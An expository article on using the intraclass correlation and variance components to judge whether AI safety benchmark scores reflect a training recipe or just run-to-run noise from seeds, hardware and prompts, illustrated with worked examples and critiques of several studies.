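# The Intraclass Correlation as a Test of Whether AI Safety Results Depend on the Training Run, Seed or Lab

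## Training runs, seeds and the intraclass correlation

Researchers usually measure the safety of a language model by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. The score describes one trained model, but readers often take it as evidence about something wider, such as the training method or the company that built the model. That inference holds only if training a model again in the same way would give about the same score. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) helps to check this by measuring the share of the total variation in a set of scores that lies between groups, such as training runs or companies.

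Training a model again does not always give the same score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions. They did this five times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a procedure. They then gave each model the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that a model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A researcher who had applied an ineffective safety intervention to one of those two models and compared it with the other could have reported a nine-point effect. Some of the nine points may come from randomness in the responses, since Fraser and colleagues give the figures while discussing responses sampled at a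 non-zero temperature (with some randomness in the choice of each word).

The project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had ranked training recipes by their accuracy on a benchmark, as if a second run of each would get the same score. When the team changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin implied by a test of 1,000 questions.

A recipe is the data, settings and method of training, excluding the random choices. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and a checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in a run. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) treat a checkpoint as one sample from its recipe. Among 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, they found only three whose documentation included results from more than one training run. More than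 half of the 200 models they picked at random listed a seed, usually the default value of 42, but a seed doesn't show how much another run's results would differ.

### The levels of variation

A safety score depends on what happened at seven levels.

| Level | What differs between two units at this level |
|---|---|
| Lab | Data, staff, methods and budget |
| Recipe | Deliberate choices of data, settings and training method |
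| Pretraining run | Starting weights, order of the data, rounding errors on the GPUs |
| Fine-tuning run | Order of the examples, starting values of any new parameters, sometimes the choice of examples; rounding errors again |
| Item (one prompt or task) | Topic and wording; another benchmark would hold other prompts |
| Sampled response | The random draw of each token; at temperature zero, rounding errors |
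| Judge's label | Which person or model decides that a response is unsafe, and how consistently |

A seed does not fully determine a run, because of rounding errors. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces can change. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this over a whole pretraining run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests in some disguise) got past a model's refusals, and correlated these rates between models. Two models that shared a pretraining run, and differed only in the seed of their later safety training, correlated at 0.985. Models from different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814. They then pretrained one model twice more from its original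 seed, with identical starting weights and data order, and models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844. Even the two reruns that shared hardware and software correlated at only 0.851. Sharing a pretraining run therefore makes models much more alike than sharing a seed does, and an analysis that groups models by seed number will treat separate runs as one.

The same arithmetic affects evaluation. A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, although many researchers assume that the output is then fixed. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes three causes of this variation, which are operations that finish in no set order (uncommon when modern language models generate text), changes in hardware or software, and changes in the other requests that the server processes in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing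 on work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation that users see to the batch. A different batch can change the order of addition, and, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit is enough to switch the chosen token when two candidates nearly tie. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the top two tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. The same paper reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a short mathematics contest was 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was about 1 point. Short refusals probably vary less than long chains of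 reasoning, which give a small difference more room to grow.

Items, responses and judges each add their own variation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was much less harmful than its base model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful prompts. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) finds that when unchanged models are scored repeatedly, a single run differs by an average of 8.3 points out of 100 from the mean of ten runs, and the mean of nine runs differs by only 0.9. The second figure is small because the nine runs are among the ten, so their mean can differ from the full mean only by a ninth of the missing run's deviation, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.9. The mean of nine new runs would typically miss the true mean by nearly three points. Judges can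 also shift every score at once. The automatic judge that Chang and colleagues used gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528, which fell to 0.278 after they audited its labels.

Textbook treatments of AI evaluation tend to leave out variation between training runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter on measurement, divides the variation in benchmark results among models, items, raters and their interactions, and counts differences between models as the signal. That works for a leaderboard, which ranks particular trained models, but for a claim about a training recipe, some of those differences are noise because they come from run-to-run variation rather than the recipe.

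### The coefficient

Schools are the standard example. Steele (2008), in *Module 5*, a course from the Centre for Multilevel Modelling in Bristol, analyses the exam scores of 33,988 Scottish pupils in 508 schools with the model

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the score of pupil *i* in school *j*, *μ* is the overall mean, *u*ⱼ is the amount by which school *j* stands above or below that mean, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains for the individual pupil. A regression of this sort, with a separate variance for each level of grouping, is a multilevel model. The variances of *u* and *e* are its variance components. If *A* is the variance between groups and *B* the variance within them, then

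ICC = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Steele estimates *A* at 60.99 and *B* at 258.36, which gives 0.19, so about 19% of the variance in exam scores lies between schools. Not all of that can be credited to the schools, because the model doesn't adjust for what pupils could do on entry. Steele notes that the share is close to 10% in studies that do.

The same number is also the correlation between the scores of two pupils from the same school. If we pick a school at random and then two of its pupils, their scores share only *u*ⱼ, so their covariance is the variance of *u*ⱼ, which is *A*. Each score has variance *A* + *B*, so the product of the two standard deviations is also *A* + *B*. The correlation is the covariance divided by that product, or *A* / (*A* + *B*). For the Scottish pupils it is 0.19. It would be zero if every school had the same average, and one if schools differed but all the pupils within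 each school scored alike. Hox, Moerbeek and van de Schoot (2018) give both interpretations in *The Basic Two-Level Regression Model*, and call the 0.36 in their example, popularity ratings of pupils in 100 classes, very high for social science.

The same calculation applies with training runs in place of schools and responses in place of pupils. Suppose models from one recipe comply with 80% of harmful requests on average, the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each response answers a different prompt. Each response counts as 1 (complies) or 0 (refuses), so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance between runs is 0.03² = 0.0009. The ICC is therefore 0.0009 / 0.16, or about 0.006, which looks negligible.

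The training run still matters, because papers report benchmark scores rather than single responses. If each observation is a benchmark score averaged over 10,000 responses, the variance within a run is divided by 10,000, to about 0.000016, while the variance between runs stays at 0.0009. The ICC is then 0.98. The same models therefore have both a response-level ICC and a score-level ICC, and an ICC is close to useless if the report doesn't say which kind it is.

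Fisher (1925) set out the intraclass correlation in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, beginning with pairs of brothers. An ordinary correlation requires putting each measurement in a particular column, such as elder or younger brother. Where that distinction is irrelevant, Fisher pooled the brothers' measurements and used their common mean. For larger groups, such as leaves from the same tree, he showed that it is simpler to use the analysis of variance, which splits the variance into a part that members of a group share and a part that they do not, and that the intraclass correlation is the shared fraction. In one of his examples, with 100 seed pods from each of 60 trees, the correlation was only 0.068, but he judged it undoubtedly real.

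Psychologists adopted the coefficient to study raters. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) treats each person or object being assessed as a group, and the ratings from different judges as the group's members. It describes six versions of the ICC, which range from 0.17 to 0.91 on one small set of ratings. A high ICC is desirable in that setting because it means that the judges agree, but a high ICC between training runs is a problem for someone who has trained only one model and wants to draw conclusions about the training recipe.

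Education and health researchers came to use the ICC as a preliminary check. Analysts first fit a model with groups and no predictors, compute the ICC, and then decide whether the main analysis needs a multilevel model. Steele follows this order with the Scottish data. The test statistic for school differences is 3,750, above the threshold of 3.84, so Steele keeps the school effects in the model.

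### Fixed and random effects

A multilevel model treats some differences as fixed effects and others as random effects. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) lists five definitions of these terms and shows that they conflict. Under the most useful one here, a fixed effect is a difference that the researcher wants to estimate for its own sake, and a random effect is a draw from a population whose variance the researcher wants to estimate. The effect of a safety intervention is therefore fixed, while a training run's deviation from its recipe's average is random, because the researcher isn't interested in that particular run. Labs are fixed effects if the study compares three named companies, and random effects if it estimates how much companies differ in general.

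The choice matters most when there are few groups. Gelman considers two groups with a great deal of data in each. The data determine both group averages almost exactly but provide very little information about the population the groups came from, because its variance must be estimated from a single difference. Similarly, 10,000 responses from each of two models give precise scores for both, but the spread of scores among models trained with the same recipe remains almost unknown.

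### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment has no replicates or the replicates are not independent. He found it in 27% of the 176 experimental studies he examined, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives a computing example in which a student simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error with *n* = 1,000,000, although the experiment has only one unit, observed a million times.

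Ten thousand responses from one model are likewise only one observation of its training recipe. With the invented figures above, the usual formula gives the score a standard error of 0.4 points. But a model typically differs from its recipe's average by about 3 points, and collecting more responses doesn't reduce that difference. The variance of the score is about 57 times what the formula assumes, a ratio that statisticians call the design effect. The difference between two models trained with this recipe would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

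Chang and colleagues' data show the same thing with real models. Each of their models gave about 64,000 responses to jailbreak prompts. When they compared two pretraining datasets using one model pretrained on each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the datasets in the opposite order from the six-model averages. Those averages include the models being compared, which if anything makes agreement more likely.

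What counts as a replicate depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to it, which in one measurement turns 195 rows of data into 75 units. This grouping is right for a claim about how a given model would behave on other prompts, but it cannot support a claim about other runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with only a few models to present differences between them as descriptions of those models. For a claim about labs in general, the unit is the lab, so a hundred runs at one company count as one replicate.

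Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating the error bar from those numbers. An experiment that compares two recipes with five runs each then has five observations per recipe. If each recipe is run only once, there is one observation per recipe and no way to estimate how much runs of the same recipe differ.

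## Choosing the groups and the version of the coefficient

An ICC divides up only random variation. If a team trains several models with a safety intervention and several without it, an ICC can't split the variance in their scores between the intervention and the seeds, because the team chose the intervention. The team should estimate the intervention's effect separately, in points on the benchmark, and compare it with the standard deviation between training runs.

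### A model for repeated runs

The model for such an experiment has six terms:

score = mean + intervention + run + item + (run × item) + residual

Each response scores 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. The intervention is a fixed effect, the same for every run in its arm (the set of runs that share a recipe). The other effects are random. The run term is how far one training run is above or below the average of its arm. The item term reflects how readily models in general comply with a given prompt, and the run-by-item term is one run's particular weakness or strength on that prompt. The residual is the variation between a model's responses to the same prompt. If each model answers each prompt only once, the residual can't be separated from the run-by-item term, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. If the intervention works better on some prompts than on others,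 the analysis also needs an intervention-by-item term, because otherwise that variation ends up in the run-by-item term.

Writing *V* for the variance of each random term, the ICC for runs is

ICC = *V*(run) / [*V*(run) + *V*(item) + *V*(run × item) + *V*(residual)]

The coefficient does not include the intervention. One could add it, but the result would be hard to interpret. For two arms of equal size whose averages are *d* points apart, the variance between the arm averages is *d*²/4. If *d* is 6 points and runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance between arms and the variance between runs are both 9, so the intervention accounts for half of the total. If the team doubles the dose and *d* rises to 12, that share becomes 80%, although the runs vary exactly as much as before.

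Estimating the recipe's share of the variance makes more sense when a study has many recipes and treats them as a sample from a larger population. Chang and colleagues did this with 25 pretraining datasets. They attributed 49% of the variance in how often their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run within a dataset, and 19% to the seed of the later safety training. Even with 25 datasets, the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

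When researchers pick a few training recipes by hand, the share of variance between recipes depends mostly on how different the recipes are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored ten snapshots from every run. Only 7 of 34 quality metrics had a share of variance between variants clearly above chance, and on several of the others a different variant scored best for each seed. But the four variants differed in only one setting. In a second set of autoencoders with much larger differences, the metrics ranked the autoencoders more similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.08. A small share of variance between variants may therefore mean that the metric is noisy or that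 the variants are nearly the same.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) treats statistical inference and reliability as separate questions. It fits multilevel models to scores from repeated training runs, then uses a likelihood ratio test for inference and the variance components to calculate how reliable the scores are.

The size of an intervention's effect can be judged by comparing it with the standard deviation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes the spread between retrained models as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". In an experiment outside language models, Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents with and without memory to find a ball in a grid world. Each kind had 30 training runs, all tested on the same 64 maps. The agents with memory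 succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the others in 58.9%. The standard deviation between runs was 8.7 points for the agents with memory and 8.2 for those without, so the 25-point gap is large, at about three standard deviations. A 5-point gap between two single runs would have been very weak evidence of an effect, because it is smaller than either standard deviation.

### One run per arm

If each arm has only one run, the difference between the two benchmark scores is

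(effect of the intervention) + (run B − run A) + (noise from items and responses)

Adding prompts reduces only the prompt-level noise in the comparison between the two models. The intervention and the difference between runs can each raise or lower the second model's compliance across the whole benchmark, so no pattern in the responses can separate them. An experiment with *a* arms and *n* runs in each has *a* × (*n* − 1) degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating the variance between runs. With one run per arm, it has none, however many prompts the benchmark has. Software may still print an ICC if the analyst enters the two models as groups, but its between-group variance then mixes the effect of the intervention with the difference between the runs.

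Medical statisticians have met the same problem in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticised a Thai trial of a therapy for older adults with depression because it had one cluster of patients per condition. This left zero degrees of freedom and completely confounded the therapy with the cluster, so they wanted the trial relabelled as a quasi-experiment. A commentary on a trial of exercise among college women, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, calls the same design a "fatal flaw" and rules out any causal inference from it. By this standard, a safety paper with one run per arm can show that two models differ, but not that the intervention caused the difference.

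Sometimes only one arm lacks replication. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* considers a trial in which everyone in one arm receives the treatment in a single group, while people in the other arm receive theirs individually. No valid test exists there either, because the data don't show how much the outcome would vary from group to group. In an AI experiment with five baseline runs and one intervention run, researchers can at least estimate the variance between baseline runs, with four degrees of freedom, and apply it to the other arm if they assume that the intervention leaves this variance unchanged. That assumption can easily fail, for instance when an intervention brings compliance close to zero, where runs can differ only slightly.

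### Nested and crossed designs

Training runs are nested in interventions, because each run belongs to only one arm. Items are usually crossed with runs, because every model answers the same prompts. Crossing helps a great deal when items vary in difficulty. For Reveron-Fonseca's agents without memory, the variance between maps was 0.0911 and the variance between runs only 0.0032. A hard map is hard for every run, so map difficulty cancels when we compare two runs on the same maps. If each run had its own random set of maps, the maps would be nested in runs, and chance differences in map difficulty would add noise to every comparison between runs.

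Using the same seed numbers in both arms, as researchers often do, may not make the paired runs any more alike, even though it can make seeds look crossed with the intervention. Reveron-Fonseca used the same 30 seeds for both kinds of agent and compared them in pairs. The 95% interval for the average gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies that the gap varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The gap between unrelated runs would vary just as much, since the two kinds of agent had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, and the square root of 8.7² + 8.2² is also about 12. A shared seed had little chance of making these pairs alike, because the two kinds of agent have different numbers of weights. But in Chang and colleagues' data, too, repeating a pretraining run with its original seed produced models barely more alike than models from different seeds.

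If a team fine-tunes each of several base models both with and without the intervention, the pretraining runs are crossed with the intervention, because each base model supplies the same weights to both arms. Whatever makes one base model safer than another then largely cancels. The fine-tuning runs are still nested. If the team uses only one base model, the result applies only to that base model, however many times they fine-tune it.

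### Response-level and score-level coefficients

The Spearman–Brown formula converts a response-level ICC into a score-level one. As before, let *A* be the variance between runs and *B* the variance within them. Averaging *k* responses divides *B* by *k*, so the ICC of the average is *A* / (*A* + *B*/*k*). Multiplying the top and bottom by *k*, and then dividing both by *A* + *B*, gives

score-level ICC = *k* · ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) · ICC)

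where the ICC on the right is the response-level one. The score-level ICC reaches one half when *k* equals *B*/*A*, which is the same as (1 − ICC)/ICC. With the response-level ICC of 0.006 from the invented example in the previous section, this takes about 177 responses. On any longer benchmark, most of the variance in scores within a recipe comes from the training run.

*How much habituation is enough?* follows Shrout and Fleiss's notation, in which the second number in the brackets shows whether an observation is a single measurement or an average. ICC(1,1) is therefore response-level and ICC(1,*k*) is score-level. In *Mapping social relevance in affective scenes*, each volunteer rated only some of the images. The study computes ICC(1,*k*) by dividing the residual variance by the number of raters per image, the same step as above.

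The first number depends on how the analysis treats the raters or, for training runs, the test items. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* describes the three versions for human raters. The first assumes that raters have no systematic bias. The second allows some raters to be harsher than others and treats them as a random sample, while the third treats them as the only raters of interest. A hard item is like a harsh rater, so the first version suits a study in which every run gets its own items and item difficulty is part of the noise. When runs share items, the second version includes item difficulty in the denominator and the third leaves it out.

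Reveron-Fonseca's variance components show how much this matters. For the agents without memory, they were 0.0032 for runs, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the run-by-map interaction and 0.1313 for the residual. These variances give the following coefficients, for one episode rather than one response.

| Variance counted as noise | Usual version | One episode | Score on 64 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, run-by-map, residual | ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*) with separate maps; ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*) with shared maps | 0.013 | 0.46 |
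| Run-by-map, residual | ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) | 0.021 | 0.58 |

The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two numbers in each row. For example, 64 × 0.021 / (1 + 63 × 0.021) is 0.58. The second row is the right one for comparing recipes on a shared benchmark, because map difficulty cancels in the comparison. For someone who cares only about these 64 maps, the run-by-map term also counts as a real difference between runs, since it would recur if the same agents faced the same maps again. Including it raises the score-level figure to 0.63. These estimates are rough even with 30 runs. Uncertainty in the run variance alone gives the 0.58 a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.69.

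The formula requires every pair of responses from a run to be equally correlated. Repeated answers to the same prompt don't meet this requirement because they also share the run-by-item term. If each agent played every map three times, the formula with *k* = 192 would give 0.80, but the variance components would give 0.77. The error is larger when the run-by-item variance is large and the benchmark is short.

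Since the denominator can change the result so much, a paper should list its variance components as well as the ratio. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, sets out separate ICCs for domains, objects and seeds over one shared denominator, so readers can compare them directly. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the effect of the denominator with simulated data in which three language models rate learners' written English under four wordings of the instructions. The reliability of a single rating is .93 for generalising only to repeated calls with the same model and wording. It falls to .74 if the learners' ranking should also hold for other models and wordings, and to .67 if their absolute scores should hold too.

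### Other uses of the same name

A high ICC between training runs is a warning that results depend on the run, although in most other settings a high ICC is desirable. Several of the papers here use a common scale that calls an ICC below 0.5 "poor" and one above 0.75 "good". Those labels should be reversed for a researcher who can do only one run per recipe.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use questions as the groups. They gave AI agents each question 64 times and computed ICC(1,1), so a high value means an agent tends to succeed every time on some questions and fail every time on others. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On FRAMES, where the agent must combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The abstract gives 0.71 as the top of the FRAMES range, but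 GPT-4o with web search reached 0.735. They did not retrain any model, so these figures do not measure variation between training runs.

The ICC depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the agent is. For this reason, it does not work to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises, as Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers to do. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes the same property in brain scans, where researchers can raise the ICC by recruiting people of more varied ages. In an extreme case, an agent that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest has an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 1. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every question has an ICC of 0, yet nearly everyone would prefer it.

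Their own results also show the problem. They report the ICC and the variance between questions, and multiplying that variance by (1/ICC − 1) gives the variance within questions.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between questions | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
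| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

All four rows are for models with web search. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o, although Mustahsan and colleagues take the doubling of the ICC as a sign that it was more consistent. GPT-5's answers to a given question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, which varied little mainly because GPT-4o nearly always failed. The ICC still rose because the variance between questions grew eightfold.

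On FRAMES, a developer who followed the rule would distrust a 14-point gain because the ICC fell. The ICC fell mostly because the questions' spread in difficulty halved as GPT-5 solved more of them. The gain is too large to be explained by randomness in the answers, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.7 points with 50 questions and 64 trials of each. Whether the gain would hold for other questions is less certain. That depends on the number of questions and how the gain varies among them, which neither model's ICC measures. A developer who needs a consistent agent should look at the variance within questions, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

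The word "seed" can cause a similar confusion. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) present a benchmark that generates reasoning problems in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. They tested eight models on two kinds of problem, using 20 sets of questions generated from different seeds, and report an ICC(2,1) of 0.949 "across seeds". The groups are the 16 combinations of model and problem type. The seeds determined the questions and the models stayed the same, so the ICC can't show whether a model retrained with a different seed would score differently.

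The 0.949 is also less reassuring about the choice of questions than it looks, because the 16 groups differ so widely. Their average accuracy ranged from 47% to 93%, so the noise from a new set of questions, about 3 points, is small by comparison. Six of the eight models scored between 87% and 93% on the easier kind of problem. Among those six, the noise is still about 3 points, but the averages and standard deviations that Sadhu and colleagues report imply an ICC of only about 0.31.

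## Estimating the coefficient from repeated training runs

To estimate an ICC for training runs, a team trains several models from one recipe, changing only the seeds, and scores their responses. It then compares how much the average score varies between runs with how much the scores vary within each run. Every model should get the same prompts, temperature, judge, hardware and batch settings, because anything else that changes between models will look like a difference between runs.

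The team must also decide how much of the training to repeat. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, argue that a run must include every random stage that the methods under comparison would repeat. The rule for choosing a checkpoint is also part of the run, so a team that normally keeps the best of several checkpoints should do so in every repeat.

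### The formula

Suppose there are *r* runs with *n* responses each. The between-run mean square, MSB, is *n* times the variance of the run averages. The within-run mean square, MSW, is the variance of the responses inside a run, averaged over the runs. As before, let *A* be the variance between groups and *B* the variance within them. MSW estimates *B*. Each run average has variance *A* + *B*/*n*, so MSB estimates *nA* + *B*. It follows that (MSB − MSW)/*n* estimates *A*, and putting these estimates into *A*/(*A* + *B*) gives

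ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*n* − 1) × MSW)

This is the response-level coefficient. The score-level coefficient is 1 − MSW/MSB. The ratio MSB/MSW, called *F*, should be close to 1 if the runs do not differ.

### A constructed example

Suppose five fine-tuning runs of one recipe each answer 440 harmful prompts, once per prompt, and comply at rates of 0.73, 0.75, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.82. The lowest and highest are the rates that Fraser and colleagues reported for two seeds on SORRY-Bench, and the three in between are invented. Assume for now that each run gets its own set of prompts.

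| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the five rates | 0.00488 / 4 | 0.00122 |
| MSB | 440 × 0.00122 | 0.5368 |
| MSW | average of *p*(1 − *p*), times 440/439 | 0.1754 |
| *F* | 0.5368 / 0.1754 | 3.06 |
| Variance between runs, *A* | (0.5368 − 0.1754) / 440 | 0.00082 |
| Response-level ICC | 0.3614 / (0.5368 + 439 × 0.1754) | 0.0047 |
| Score-level ICC | 1 − 1/3.06 | 0.67 |

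The five rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Noise from prompts and responses alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs. The response-level ICC is again much smaller than the score-level ICC, but even 0.0047 is enough to triple the variance of a 440-prompt score.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) objects to coefficients built on whole-dataset scores, because changing the size of the dataset can give them any value. It recommends measuring the noise on single inputs instead. The objection is fair, since the example's score-level ICC would be 0.17 with 44 prompts per run and 0.95 with 4,400, even though the runs would differ by the same 2.9 points. The score-level ICC is still useful if a paper reports the number of prompts beside it.

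Neither version measures how large the differences between runs are. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers from different seeds. They then applied several unlearning methods, which make a trained model forget chosen data, ten times to each classifier. For one method, UNSIR, the ICC for accuracy on the forgotten data averaged 0.52, so about half the variance came from differences between the starting classifiers. Two other methods are deterministic, so repeating them on the same classifier gives the same result and their ICC is exactly 1. But for accuracy on the remaining data, the variance between training seeds averaged 93 for one of them and 0.06 for the other, or standard deviations of about 10 and 0.25 percentage points. A single training run would therefore be badly misleading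 for the first of these methods but harmless for the second, even though their ICCs are the same.

### How little five runs establish

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a confidence interval for the ICC that is exact if both the run effects and the noise are normally distributed, along with seven alternatives. For a 95% interval, the analyst divides the observed *F* by the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the *F* distribution with *r* − 1 and *r*(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom, then substitutes each result for *F* in (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *n* − 1) to get the lower and upper limits.

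In the example, the percentiles are 2.79 and 0.121. Dividing 3.06 by them gives 1.10 and 25.3, so the 95% interval for the response-level ICC runs from about 0.0002 to 0.052. The interval is 0.09 to 0.96 for the score-level ICC and 0.6 to 10 points for the standard deviation between runs. The five runs are fairly good evidence that retraining changes the score (*p* is about 0.016), but we can estimate the size of the effect only very imprecisely from them.

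Most researchers use the simpler Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Mondal and colleagues note its poor statistical properties, and it does badly here, running from −0.004 to 0.013. Its upper end is a quarter of the exact interval's, and a reader relying on it would conclude that the runs vary by at most 5 points.

Adding prompts would not make the estimate much more precise. Even with unlimited prompts, the true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five runs. With twenty runs, the range narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. *Intraclass correlation* shows the same pattern in simulations, where estimates cluster more tightly around a true value of 0.5 as the number of groups rises from 20 to 400.

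A real study with far more runs still gives an imprecise estimate. Knopov and Shvai analysed the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned with five seeds. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, they report an *F* of 1.73 for the pretraining seed. Each observation is the whole score from one fine-tuning run, with five per pretrained copy, so the ICC is 0.73/5.73, or 0.13. Even with 125 fine-tuning runs, the exact interval extends from about −0.01 to 0.33.

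The estimate is negative whenever *F* is below 1. This can happen even though a true share of variance cannot be negative, because the estimate is calculated from the difference between two noisy quantities. If retraining made no difference, 59% of five-run experiments like the one above would give a negative estimate, and 14% still would if the true standard deviation between runs were 2.9 points. Many programs replace a negative value with zero, and a paper may then report that seeds have no effect. Reporting the interval avoids this mistake. If *F* had been 0.8, for example, the point estimate would be zero, but the interval would include standard deviations of up to 4.7 points.

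The estimate also tends to be too low. MSB and MSW are each unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates can be biased. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* (Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations with 10 groups and a moderate ICC, in which the estimate was about 6% too low when the group effects were normal and 12% too low when they were skewed. The bias was small for coefficients near 0 or 1, so it has little effect on the response-level figure of 0.0047. It has a much larger effect on the score-level figure. If the true value were 0.67, estimates from five runs would have a median of 0.61 but a mean of only 0.35, because the run averages occasionally fall close together by chance and produce a very negative estimate.

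### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian models

Mean squares are awkward to use when runs have different numbers of responses or the model has several random terms, so most software then uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the variance components that make the data most probable, but it does not account for the overall mean being estimated from the same data, so it underestimates the variance between runs. In the example, this is equivalent to multiplying MSB by 4/5, which lowers the ICC from 0.0047 to 0.0033. REML corrects for this underestimate by using only the part of the data that does not depend on the mean or other fixed effects. When every run has the same number of responses, REML gives the same estimate as the mean squares, or zero if that estimate is negative.

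*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) fits such a model to results from 20 seeds. The between-seed variance is 7.15 and the residual variance is 237.81, so the ICC is 2.9%. The paper calls this correlation negligible, though 2.9% can matter a great deal if many observations share a seed. It also checks its other results with a bootstrap that resamples whole seeds instead of single observations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, uses a REML model that treats the domain of a conversation as a fixed effect and the scenarios and repeated trials as random effects. On all nine metrics, the trials varied more than the scenarios, even though nothing was retrained.

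Hagmann and colleagues demonstrate what they call variance component analysis on a fine-tuning method for summarising news articles that a public leaderboard had ranked first. They ran the method with three values of a regularisation setting, two kinds of noise and five seeds, for a total of 30 runs, and scored each summary by ROUGE, a measure of its overlap with a reference summary. The best run beat the best baseline. Averaged over all 30 runs, however, the new method scored below the baseline, 42.2 against 44.2 on one version of ROUGE, and the variance components indicated why.

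| Source of variance | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 55.8% | 62.7% | 47.9% |
| Regularisation setting | 15.0% | 8.3% | 28.4% |
| Seed | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Kind of noise | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Residual | 27.1% | 28.3% | 23.4% |

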